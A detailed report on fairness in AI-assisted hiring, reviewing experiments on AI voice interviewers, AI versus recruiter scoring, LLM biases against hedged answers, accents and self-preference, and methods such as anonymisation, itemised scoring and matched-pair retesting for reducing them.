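These experiments measure recruiters' opinions of candidates, but the interviewer can also affect what a candidate says. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment on this with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large US and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications. It randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

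The agent introduced itself as an AI and followed the recruiters' interview guide, which covers up to 14 topics. Candidates then took a written test of English and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results before deciding whether to make an offer. The table compares the applicants who had no choice of interviewer.

| Share of all applicants who | Recruiter asked the questions | AI asked the questions | Relative increase |
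|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The AI therefore led to about one extra offer for every 100 applicants. The later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired through AI interviews were no less productive. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be lower quality.

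The experiment tests the effect of who asks the interview questions. Recruiters scored the interviews in every group and made every decision, so the results can't show whether software would score candidates fairly.

In the human group, the recruiter who interviewed an applicant also judged the interview, whereas in the AI group recruiters judged interviews they hadn't taken part in. Some of the improvement could come from this separation rather than from the AI's interviewing. An extra group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another judged, would have shown how much.

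#### What changed in the conversations

Jabarian and Henkel analysed the transcripts to find out why offers rose. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviews. Recruiters ended more interviews early than the AI did, for example because the candidate lived too far away.

In interviews held by recruiters, candidates were more likely to get an offer if they had more back-and-forth with the interviewer, used a wider vocabulary and spoke in more complex sentences. They were less likely to get one if they asked more questions or often said things like "mm-hm" and "right". The finding about questions resembles the worry on r/jobs that asking them counts against a candidate. It doesn't prove that recruiters penalise questions, because candidates with weaker English may ask for more clarification. The link between back-and-forth and offers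 may also arise because an interview that ends early has little back-and-forth and no offer.

Candidates asked fewer questions and said "mm-hm" less often when they spoke to the AI. If recruiters do penalise these habits, the AI helped by giving candidates fewer chances to show them, without changing the recruiters' preferences.

#### Reported discrimination

In a survey after the interviews, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the AI felt that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. The second figure represents only 22 people, and only 14% of applicants who received the survey completed it. The question was about gender, so the answers don't show whether the AI reduced bias over accent or manner. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* quotes Jabarian on the halving of reported discrimination,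 but he cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

When candidates could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a person, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language against 3.37. If recruiters noticed this pattern, they might start to treat choosing the AI as a bad sign.

The averages could also hide harm to a minority of candidates. The agent had technical problems in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the candidate refused to continue with an AI. The agent also relied on speech recognition to choose its next question, so errors caused by a candidate's accent could lead to the wrong follow-up. An employer repeating the experiment should compare offer rates within each accent group as well as overall.

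Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

### When AI and recruiters score the same interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which software scored applicants' interview answers. The researchers, economists at Monash University and elsewhere, advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the US in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to an asynchronous interview with five questions, answered in audio or video. They invited 94 to a live Zoom interview and asked 667 only to click a link to confirm their interest.

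#### Who dropped out

Of the applicants asked to click the link, 85% did so, compared with 68% of those asked to do the Zoom interview and 40% of those asked to do the asynchronous one. Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those with CV scores in the top quarter, 70% completed the Zoom interview and 40% completed the asynchronous one.

Men and women were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the asynchronous interview. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. Telling candidates that an AI would assess them lowered it by 3 points, but that drop could be due to chance.

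To find out why people dropped out, the economists showed the adverts to 606 people with suitable skills and described one type of interview to each. Those who read about the asynchronous interview rated it less fair than those who read about the Zoom interview (6.64 out of 10, compared with 7.84). They also guessed that the employer had invited more of the applicants (35%, compared with 21%), which made their own chances seem worse. People who drop out never receive a score, so testing only the scoring would miss any unfairness at this stage.

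#### How the scores differed

The AI and four professional recruiters each scored the 1,019 candidates in the main analysis, using the same criteria. The AI, a commercial tool trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews, read only the transcripts, while the recruiters heard or watched the recordings. The table shows who made up the top quarter by the AI's scores and by the recruiters' scores.

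| Group | Share of all candidates | Share of recruiters' top quarter | Share of AI's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Black, Hispanic and Native American or Pacific Islander candidates | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The recruiters' shortlist was closer than the AI's to the mix of people who took the interview, although Avery and colleagues present these results as evidence that AI may produce more diverse shortlists. Women were about 84% as likely as men to make the recruiters' list, while men were about 65% as likely as women to make the AI's, which is below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor would calculate these ratios separately for each of the three jobs, which had very different proportions of women.

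The AI may have scored women higher because they gave better answers, not because it was biased. When the economists controlled for candidates' characteristics, the gap fell by half, from 0.19 to 0.095 points on the AI's five-point scale.

The recruiters could also react to an accent or a face, which the AI wasn't given, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of who scored from the effect of what they scored. Having some recruiters score the transcripts would separate the two, much as Whelpley and May did with autistic speakers.

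#### Which scores were better

Avery and colleagues looked up the candidates on LinkedIn a year later. A candidate whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. In a model that included both scores, the increases were 6.8 points for the AI's and 0.9 for the recruiters'. But the AI's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the difference between the AI and the recruiters wasn't significant at the 5% level.

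Finding a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. Many large employers use this AI tool, so candidates it scores highly may be more likely to get jobs at other companies partly because the same tool assesses them there. Its scores would then predict who gets hired even if they were biased.

The economists also found three weaknesses in the recruiters' scoring:

- **Anchoring.** Recruiters' scores for the later questions had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first, against 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Avery and colleagues conclude that recruiters settled on an early impression. But a candidate has the same voice and face in all five answers, so a steady reaction to accent or appearance would produce the same result.
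- **Time of day.** Recruiters gave low scores in the late morning and higher ones around midday and in the evening. Their scores also predicted new jobs less well as the day went on.
- **Compression.** Nearly half of the recruiters' scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5. So many candidates tied that the recruiters' top 10% and top 25% were the same people.

These findings come from four people, who may not be typical. When all four scored the same 100 candidates, their scores correlated at 0.66, so they agreed fairly well but not closely.

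### What happens when recruiters see the scores

*Voice AI in Firms* presents evidence that recruiters judge candidates differently when an AI is involved, even if it only asks the interview questions. Among walk-in candidates, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview score was associated with a 9.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of an offer when a recruiter held the interview, but only 4.4 points when the AI did. The corresponding increase for the language test was 10.8 points with a recruiter and 13.6 with the AI. Both changes were smaller after controlling for other differences between applicants.

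Relying more on a test can reduce the influence of a recruiter's preference for certain voices. But this test covered reading and writing, so it could count against a candidate who speaks English clearly and writes it badly, even for a phone job.

Recruiters may also follow a score too closely. Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Advice can also reduce bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found in an experiment that evaluators rated women below men, and that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed the gap.

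Employers can't safely assume that either recruiters or AI will be fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, an AI that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation made the recruiters' lists fairer still. In the Monash experiment, the AI's list, not the recruiters', favoured women. The tools, jobs and recruiters all differed, so an employer has to test its own combination.

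*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) found that finalists chosen with the help of an AI interview passed a final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen by résumé. The final interviewers didn't know how each finalist had been chosen, which is good practice. But if the AI and the interviewers both rate fluent talkers higher, the AI's finalists will pass more often whether or not they are better at the job, so agreement between the AI and a recruiter doesn't prove that the AI chose well.

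### Testing the pair

The test uses the same matched pairs as a test of software, such as 200 answers each recorded in two accents. The employer has them evaluated by the software alone, by recruiters who can't see the software's scores, and by recruiters who can.

Each recruiter should hear only one version of each answer, because they would recognise an answer they had already heard. Half the recruiters hear answer 1 in accent A and answer 2 in accent B, and the other half hear the reverse. Teló and colleagues similarly divided 32 recordings into 16 balanced lists of four. Because recruiters' scores drift during the day, each version should come up equally often in the morning and the evening. The recordings should also go into the normal queue where possible, since recruiters may take more care if they know they are being tested.

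The results might look like this:

| Who decides | Accent A passes | Accent B passes | Style penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Recruiters alone | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Recruiters who see the score | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

If recruiters weighted the score and their own opinion equally, the penalty in the last row would be roughly 9 points. A penalty of 15 suggests that they treat a low score as confirming their own doubts. In that case, the employer would do better to fix the software's penalty or change when recruiters see the score, even though the software looks fairer than the recruiters.

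Another test can show how much recruiters rely on the software's score. The employer asks recruiters to rate past candidates' answers, with the displayed score raised by half a point for some recruiters and unchanged for the others. If the first group's ratings are 0.3 points higher, about 60% of any error in the score carries over into recruiters' ratings. An accent penalty of 0.4 points in the software would then lower a recruiter's rating by 0.24 points, even if that recruiter had no bias. The employer must never run this test on live candidates, because false scores could lose someone a job.

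Recruiters are less consistent than software, so testing them takes more answers. With a correlation of 0.66 between recruiters, as in the Monash experiment, about 130 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations. About 25 would be enough for a penalty as large as the 0.47 that Spence and colleagues found. These figures assume that many recruiters take part. If only three do, the result applies only to those three and may change when one leaves.

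The employer should also check how recruiters override the software in real decisions. If the software rejects 100 candidates with each accent, and recruiters reinstate 20 with accent A but only 8 with accent B, the gap comes from the recruiters. Real candidates differ in ability as well as accent, so a gap like this is a reason to run the matched-pair test, not proof of bias.

Recruiters should work at their usual speed during the test. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each test recording but thirty seconds on each real one could pass easily and still reject real candidates for their accents.

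## Changing what the evaluator sees and how it scores

An employer that finds a style penalty can change the evaluator, for example with a new instruction, or change what the evaluator receives, for example by sending a transcript instead of a recording. Either change can shrink the penalty and still make the scores worse. For example, giving everyone the same score removes the penalty but makes the scores useless for hiring.

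### Instructions and voting against self-preference

The easiest change is to add a sentence or two to the model's instructions. After measuring how strongly LLMs preferred their own résumé summaries, Xu and colleagues told three of them to judge only content quality and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a summary. They also tried a panel in which the original model voted with two much smaller ones, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, that had little or no self-preference. The table gives the gap between how often a model, or its panel, picked the model's own summary and how often it picked the human one.

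| Model | No change | With the instruction | With the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues report relative reductions of 17% to 63%, although their figures for Llama's panel give a reduction of 71%. The instruction had a large effect only on Llama, and GPT-4o still picked its own summary about 80% of the time.

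The panel's gap was 30%, compared with 82% for GPT-4o alone, but random votes from the two small models could account for most of the improvement. If the small models voted at random, they would disagree half the time, and the large model would decide. The other half of the time they would agree, favouring the human summary as often as the machine-written one. This would halve the gap to 41%.

Random votes would also make the panel worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified of two candidates 96% of the time. Adding two random voters would lower that to 73%. Xu and colleagues measured how much bias remained after each change but didn't test whether the models still picked the better summary, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy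 the panel lost.

### Three attempts to remove the hedging penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues tried to close the scoring gap between confident and hedged interview answers in three cumulative steps. They first told the models to give equally strong answers the same rating whether or not the candidate hedged. Then they asked the models to explain their reasoning before scoring and showed them three pairs of answers that deserved equal marks. Finally, they retrained the models on pairs of hedged and confident answers. The table shows how many points lower hedged answers scored on the five-point scale.

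| Model | No change | Instruction | Plus reasoning and examples | Plus retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | – |
| OLMoE | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |

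On average, the instruction reduced the penalty by 11%, and adding reasoning and examples increased the reduction to 23%. But the instruction barely changed the penalty for Llama 3.1 8B and slightly increased it for Command R+ and OLMoE. With reasoning and examples, the penalty for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B was larger than it was originally. Some of the smaller changes could be noise, since each model scored only 20 interviews per condition. Even so, an employer can't assume that a fix that worked on one model will work on another.

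Kharchenko and colleagues report that retraining reduced the penalty by 66%, but this figure compares the average of the five models they could retrain with the original average of all seven. One of the two they did not retrain, Llama 3.3 70B, had by far the largest penalty. For the five alone, the reduction is 59%, and nearly all of it came from four models because retraining undid most of OLMoE's earlier improvement.

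The examples in the prompt may also teach a model to ignore real differences. In one pair, "I know how to use Python and SQL" and "I'm fairly comfortable using" them count as equal, though an interviewer could reasonably take the two statements as different levels of skill. The prompt includes an instruction not to penalise hedging unless it changes the meaning, and here it arguably does.

Retraining carries a bigger risk, because the model could become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The training formula pushes a model to give both versions of an answer the same score, to spread its probability over the five marks in the same way, and to represent the two versions similarly inside the network. It also discourages high scores in general. Nothing in the formula rewards a model for telling a good answer from a bad one, so a model that gave every answer a 1 would satisfy it. The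 test couldn't have detected this problem, because the benchmark has one competent answer to each question, in two wordings, and no weak ones. This kind of retraining also requires access to the model's internal weights, which an employer that rents a scoring product doesn't have.

### Why telling a model to ignore style may not work

Telling a model to ignore style leaves the hedges in the text. The model doesn't score content and style separately, so it has no style score to leave out. By the time it produces a score, phrases like "I think" may already have affected its estimate of how much the candidate knows. This would explain why Llama 3.3 70B rated hedged answers lower on technical understanding as well as clarity.

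Anti-bias instructions that work in a simple test can also fail in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave LLMs one of four such instructions and asked them whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or sex. The models showed little bias until the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the same instructions, interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%, favouring Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks didn't test communication style, but if instructions fail on race and sex, which AI companies work hard on, there is little reason to trust them on hedging.

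Asking a model for its reasons may not expose its bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models justified biased decisions in neutral-sounding language. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 LLMs judge résumés with and without giving a short explanation. The gaps between ethnic groups were sometimes larger when the models explained their judgments.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models themselves. They recorded each model's internal activity on texts about, for example, Black and white people, and found the direction in which the two sets differed. As the model read a résumé, they set its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averaged 4 and the other 10, every résumé would be set to 7. Differences between groups typically fell below 1%, even when the clue to race was a college such as Morehouse.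 Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3.

This method may not work as well for style. Race has no bearing on whether someone can do the job, but hedging sometimes reflects real doubt. Removing a "hedging direction" might also remove the model's ability to detect that a candidate is guessing. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

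### Removing cues before scoring

If a model can't ignore a cue, the employer can remove the cue before the model sees it. This is more dependable than instructing the model to ignore it, but only if the employer removes the cue completely and keeps everything relevant to the job.

#### Audio, video and layout

Scoring a transcript hides every candidate's voice and face from the evaluator. ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women* recommends an "accent blind" process, although the Australian accent experiment it describes measured the bias but did not test the remedy. Whelpley and May's experiment offers direct evidence that transcripts can help autistic speakers.

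Transcription can add errors, as the example of the deaf applicant and the late parcel showed. It also preserves the candidate's choice of words, so any penalty for wording remains. For a telephone job, the employer can still use transcripts for the interview and test speech separately in the phone-audio exercise.

Layout is easier to strip, and evidence from outside hiring suggests that it affects LLMs' judgments. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLMs pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. In a subsample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, whereas two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. These were answers to chatbot questions, not résumés, but LLMs may well favor formatted résumés too.

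An employer can convert every résumé to plain text under the same headings before scoring, as long as the software extracts the text in the right order. For a graphic designer, the layout may be the best evidence in the application, so the employer should keep it.

#### Names and other signs of identity

Anonymising software deletes names, photographs and addresses but usually leaves languages, hobbies and volunteering. Tan and colleagues tested how much these details reveal. They wrote 100 résumés for real Singapore job adverts and made 4,000 variants by adding details typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The AI models they tested could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, but Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 0.972 out of 1 to 0.130 when the languages were removed. Hobbies and activities revealed gender. The models tended to favour details associated with Chinese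 and Caucasian men, although every variant had the same qualifications.

Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as kompang drumming for Malay candidates, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less about ethnicity. Deleting languages and hobbies too would remove little useful information about a software engineer, but speaking Tamil could be a real advantage in customer service. Employers can check the task list and keep a language only if the job uses it.

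Deleting a name may also fail to remove its influence, because an LLM that was given the name when writing the résumé could have worded the rest differently. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger and Veit (2026) generated German résumés from real, anonymous job profiles, changing only the applicant's name. They then removed the identifying details and examined whether gender and ethnicity were still recoverable. An employer can use a similar test by asking a model to guess each candidate's group from the anonymised text. If the guesses are much better than chance, the text still contains clues to group membership, though that doesn't prove that the scorer uses them.

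#### Rewriting every answer in one style

Software could go further and rewrite all the answers in the same plain style, removing hedges, dialect grammar and long words before scoring. This might also reduce self-preference, because one LLM would have written every version. No evidence in this report shows that rewriting works in hiring, and research on rewriting for other purposes gives reasons for caution.

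*Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) used LLMs to rewrite Greek proverbs from dialect into standard Greek. Native speakers rated separately whether the rewrites removed the dialect and whether they kept the meaning. A rewrite can succeed at one and fail at the other. A similar tool used in hiring might change a candidate's meaning by turning "I helped with the migration" into "I led the migration", or by removing the "I think" from an engineer's guess about the cause of a fault.

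*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in many personal writing styles and used an automatic check to discard rewrites that had changed the meaning. More rewrites failed the check for some styles than for others. An employer who rewrites candidates' answers into a standard style can't simply discard the failures, because each one belongs to a candidate. Errors would probably be most common for people whose style is furthest from the standard, the same people the rewriting is supposed to help.

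Even if the software changes an important fact in only 3% of answers, about 14% of candidates will have at least one answer that misrepresents them if each interview has five answers. A safer design keeps the original answer, scores both versions, and sends them to a person when the scores differ by more than a set amount.

#### Converting accents

Voice software can change a speaker's accent while keeping the words. *PHONOS* (2026) describes a system that does this in real time. According to the paper, ordinary voice conversion separates the content of speech from the speaker's identity, then generates new audio with a different identity. Some of the accent can survive, so accent converters also have to alter the pronunciation. An earlier system had a delay of 0.8 seconds, which a listener in a live interview could mistake for hesitation.

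Most of the arguments for converting accents in hiring come from companies that sell the software. *Hire Talent, Not Accent* (Young, 2025), written for the accent-translation company Sanas, argues that call-centre employers reject people for their accents even when they speak English well. The experiments on human listeners support that claim, but they don't show that Sanas's software solves the problem.

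Accent conversion can add errors, because software that misrecognises a sound will replace it with the wrong one. It also leaves other features of the voice unchanged. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) used cloned voices to put the same questions to three speech models. One model's replies were more similar to the question when an Eastern European voice sounded female than when it sounded male (similarity scores of 0.77 and 0.65). The team used only one speaker for each combination of accent and gender, so the difference could be specific to those two voices. The result still gives reason to doubt that changing only the accent would produce equal treatment.

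There is also a moral objection to accent conversion. *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of accents in synthetic voice services, warns that voice AI can marginalise people's linguistic identities. Anonymous résumés also hide who people are, but they remove the name from every application, whereas a converter replaces one group's accent with another's and so treats the favoured accent as neutral. A converted voice may get someone a job they would otherwise lose, but the people who face the prejudice have to hide their accents and will still face it once they start work. Even if the tool is optional, refusing it may count against a candidate.

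A transcript avoids most of this because it leaves out the candidate's voice. Accent conversion makes more sense as a way for employers to test whether a scorer penalises an accent.

#### Avatars

An avatar replaces the candidate's face with an animated one. In *Implicit Bias in Hiring*, Trifilo, Blau and Reeck (2026) asked experienced professional women to rate female candidates shown as avatars. The avatars looked white, Asian or racially unidentifiable, and the candidates had either strong or ambiguous qualifications. The avatar's apparent race did not significantly affect how well the candidate seemed to fit or whether raters recommended a final interview.

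The raters showed no measurable bias against the identifiable avatars, so the experiment doesn't show that masking reduces bias. It may also have been unable to detect such bias. The Translational Research Center's *Implicit Bias in Hiring* (2025), a summary of the dissertation behind the paper, also reports no significant difference between strong and ambiguous candidates. If the ratings didn't reflect a difference in qualifications, they could easily have failed to reflect a difference due to race.

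The masks did hide race, but raters who were uncomfortable with avatars sometimes gave lower scores. That would be unfair if only some candidates used avatars. An avatar also keeps the candidate's voice, and may copy an autistic candidate's unusual gaze or gestures. When the job doesn't require showing one's face, leaving out the video is simpler.

### Scoring narrow items with quoted evidence

Another way to reduce the influence of style is to ask evaluators specific questions about what the candidate said. Polish, accent and confidence can affect the answer to "How strong was this candidate?" much more than the answer to "Did the candidate say what they did next for the customer?"

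The employer turns each task on the job's list into a few such items. For every item, the model copies the passage that supports a yes, or answers no if it finds none. Ordinary software then checks that the passage really appears in the transcript and adds up the marks. Here is how that would work with two versions of an answer about the late parcel:

| Item | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Mark for each |
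|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cause | "I checked the address" | "I guess the first thing was the address, so I checked it" | 1 |
| Accepts responsibility | "found our mistake" | "It was our mistake, I think" | 1 |
| Takes action | "sent a replacement that afternoon" | "sent a replacement that afternoon" | 1 |

The quotations make it harder for the model to invent a reason, and a reviewer can check them in seconds. They are better evidence than a free-form explanation, which may justify a score the model had already reached. The model can still quote selectively, or miss an item the candidate expressed in an unfamiliar dialect.

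A written scale alone isn't enough to prevent bias against hedged answers. The prompt in Kharchenko and colleagues' benchmark included a five-point scale, but its levels were general ("Many good examples", "Few good examples"), and hedged answers still lost marks.

Soumik's trial is the nearest test of itemised scoring, although it compared chatbot answers. The models scored five criteria, reasoned step by step, or did both with the answers shown in each order. The combination raised agreement with human judges by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could have been due to chance. Even the best set-up agreed with people only 71% of the time. Scoring the criteria alone produced no clear gains, perhaps because the models' separate verdicts didn't have to match those scores. Software, not the model, should therefore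 add up the scores.

Narrow scoring items take time to write, and they miss good answers that nobody anticipated. Talkative candidates may mention more of the listed points by chance, and coached candidates may learn the list. An employer can miss fewer of these good answers by letting the scorer flag unusual ones for a person to read, without adding marks for them.

### Keeping information in separate stages

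Some irrelevant facts affect a decision only because the evaluator happens to learn them during the hiring process. For example, the recruiter who arranged an awkward interview time may also score the interview, and the file that lists someone's skills may also show that they refused AI evaluation. He, Deng and colleagues (2025), who studied r/jobs, propose in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* that hiring be split into modules that pass on only what the next one needs. Software would separate CV collection from evaluation, so evaluators wouldn't know how an application arrived, and would extract and anonymise the content before anyone judged it. The employer would also tell candidates that evaluators can't see their choice of interview time or their decisions to opt out.

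An employer could apply the idea like this:

| Stage | What it handles | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Channel, date, opt-outs, contact details | The application under a candidate number |
| Extraction | The original file and its layout | Plain text of skills and experience |
| Scheduling | Availability, time zone, adjustments for disability | The interview transcript |
| Scoring | The text and transcript | A mark and quotation for each item |
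| Decision | Marks and quotations | An offer or a rejection |

He and colleagues also suggest that hiring software should prompt employers to consider whether they need photos or recordings before requesting them. The employers hiring the engineer and the telephone agent don't need them. An employer that wants video to check a candidate's identity can do that at the scheduling stage without showing the video to the scorer. If an employer does need video, He and colleagues suggest using avatars, or software that strips identifying facial information from the data.

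These proposals are untested. He and colleagues based them on job seekers' complaints and call the ideas about photos and video "largely conceptual". The experiment with AI interviewers in the Philippines suggests that separation may help, but it didn't test separation on its own.

Separation can hide mistakes as well as bias. If the extraction software drops a position from someone's work history, the scorer can't notice. A scorer who doesn't know that a candidate used a sign-language interpreter may misread pauses caused by the interpreting. Hiding the interview time wouldn't stop recruiters' standards from drifting during the day unless they score recordings or transcripts in random order. In a small firm, one person may do all five jobs and can at most score the answers before opening the rest of the file.

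### Retesting after a change

After any of these changes, the employer should rerun the matched pairs at the same pass mark. In the earlier worked example, 60% of plain answers and 42% of hedged ones passed. Suppose the employer tries narrow items, and separately tries a panel whose two extra members turn out to vote at random:

| | Original scorer | Narrow items | Panel with two random voters |
|---|---|---|---|
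| Plain answers that pass | 60% | 56% | 55% |
| Hedged answers that pass | 42% | 52% | 46% |
| Style penalty | 18 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Better answer chosen, out of 100 pairs | 90 | 88 | 70 |

If the new figures for narrow items come from 20 answers that pass only when plain and 12 that pass only when hedged, McNemar's statistic is (20 − 12)²/32 = 2. That is below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so the remaining penalty could be due to chance. It could also be real, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. The original interval was 11 to 25 points, so the employer can say that the penalty has fallen but not that it has disappeared.

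The last row checks whether the scorer still measures ability. Castleman and colleagues provide a way to do this without knowing who would do the job well. They wrote a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removed some required qualifications to make a weaker version or added preferred ones to make a stronger version. A valid scorer should choose the stronger résumé in each pair. They also reworded résumés without changing the qualifications, and a valid scorer should rate these versions as equal. Several models picked the stronger résumé in no more than 95% of pairs. Models did worse when the two résumés were closer in qualifications, so the check should include close pairs.

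For interviews, the employer can remove a job-relevant step from a good answer, such as the replacement parcel, and check whether evaluators still prefer the complete version. In the example, the random panel halves the style penalty but picks the better answer in 20 fewer of 100 pairs. If 24 pairs went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, McNemar's test statistic is (24 − 4)²/28 = 14.3, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The employer should reject that panel even though the style penalty fell.

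Some of the pairs should compare a strong answer in hedged language with a weak answer in confident language. A scorer can do well on style and ability separately but still choose wrongly when the two conflict, and so reject a capable candidate.

A change can also shrink the penalty just by making the scorer stricter. If only 5% of plain answers pass, the penalty can't exceed 5 percentage points, however biased the scorer is. When the pass rate changes a lot, the employer should adjust the pass mark until the pass rate returns to its old level, then compare the penalties.

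The retest should use the employer's real job adverts and company details, because Karvonen and Marks' instructions failed only when such details were present. It also needs pairs that were not used to write the new instructions or train the model. It should cover accent and dialect even if the change targeted hedging, because Kharchenko and colleagues warn that reducing one bias can introduce or amplify another.

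## Changing how candidates take part and how recruiters decide

Even a scorer that doesn't penalize style can judge only the answers it receives. Candidates who run out of time, can't follow a question without captions or give up halfway lose out before scoring begins. Employers can prevent some of this by changing the application and the interview, and they can also change how recruiters decide.

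### Time, preparation and wording

*How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience* (Orji, 2025) reports four mock-interview studies. In one, 185 people had one, three or five minutes for each of four answers, and trained raters scored the three-minute group highest. The time limit affected how clear and relevant the answers seemed, but not how competent the speakers seemed. A badly chosen limit can therefore lower scores for reasons that have little to do with ability.

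Long time limits can hurt candidates because no interviewer is there to end the answer. When Orji analysed recordings of 114 people, about 80% kept talking after clearly finishing at least one of their three answers. Raters who saw a whole answer found it less persuasive than those who saw only the part before the first ending. Orji suggests telling candidates before each question to use as much or as little time as they need, and letting them hide the countdown, but didn't test either idea.

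A three-minute limit on answers won't suit everyone. A candidate who speaks 150 words a minute can say 450 words in that time, while one whose stammer halves that rate can say only 225. Extra time on request lets both give the same answer.

Evidence on preparation is mixed. Orji interviewed 274 people for an imaginary job as a customer service manager. Half had 12 to 27 seconds to read each question before recording began, and the others started when they were ready. The extra time didn't improve their scores, although it did in earlier experiments that Orji cites. These results don't show whether sending questions a day ahead helps, since that also lets a candidate look up dates or book an interpreter. If the job requires quick reactions, as telephone work does, the employer can test them in the role-played call.

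The wording of the questions mattered more. Half of the 274 people got ordinary questions, such as "Tell me about a time you handled multiple demands". The other half were asked to describe a time when they did this at their best. The second group's answers scored higher and more often told a specific story, and this group reported no more deception than the first. Asking people about their best might help modest candidates in particular, because it makes boasting acceptable for everyone, but Orji didn't test that.

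Although the answers were better, Orji concludes that the "at your best" wording may have made the interview less valid. Interview scores predicted how people rated their own helpfulness at work beyond their core tasks, but the link was strongest with ordinary questions and little preparation time. However, people who promote themselves in interviews probably also rate their own work generously, so the weaker link could mean that the new wording reduced the influence of self-promotion. Deciding between these explanations would require managers' ratings or measured output.

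Information about the evaluator also changes what candidates say. Orji had 160 people apply to a company interested in sustainability. Half saw only the evaluator's name, and the others saw a LinkedIn profile with a post about wind turbines. Those who saw the profile ingratiated themselves more, for example by stressing shared values, and focused less on showing that they fitted the job, but fewer of them mentioned faking. An employer could avoid encouraging flattery by telling candidates the evaluator's role and the scoring criteria instead of the evaluator's interests.

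### Other ways to answer

Some platforms let candidates re-record an answer. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) compared this with letting candidates correct the automatic transcript. Of 90 participants, 30 could only re-record, 30 could only edit the transcript, and 30 could choose between the two. They rated their experience from 1 to 5.

| | Re-record | Edit the transcript | Choose either |
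|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 3.57 | 3.68 | 3.49 |
| Able to express themselves | 3.21 | 3.32 | 2.97 |
| Confidence | 3.32 | 3.50 | 3.53 |

The differences are small, and nobody scored the answers for hiring, but the comments show drawbacks to each option. People who could only re-record had to repeat a whole answer to fix one slip, and some settled for a poor recording. Some who could edit kept rewriting because they worried about their tone. People who could choose sometimes second-guessed their choice.

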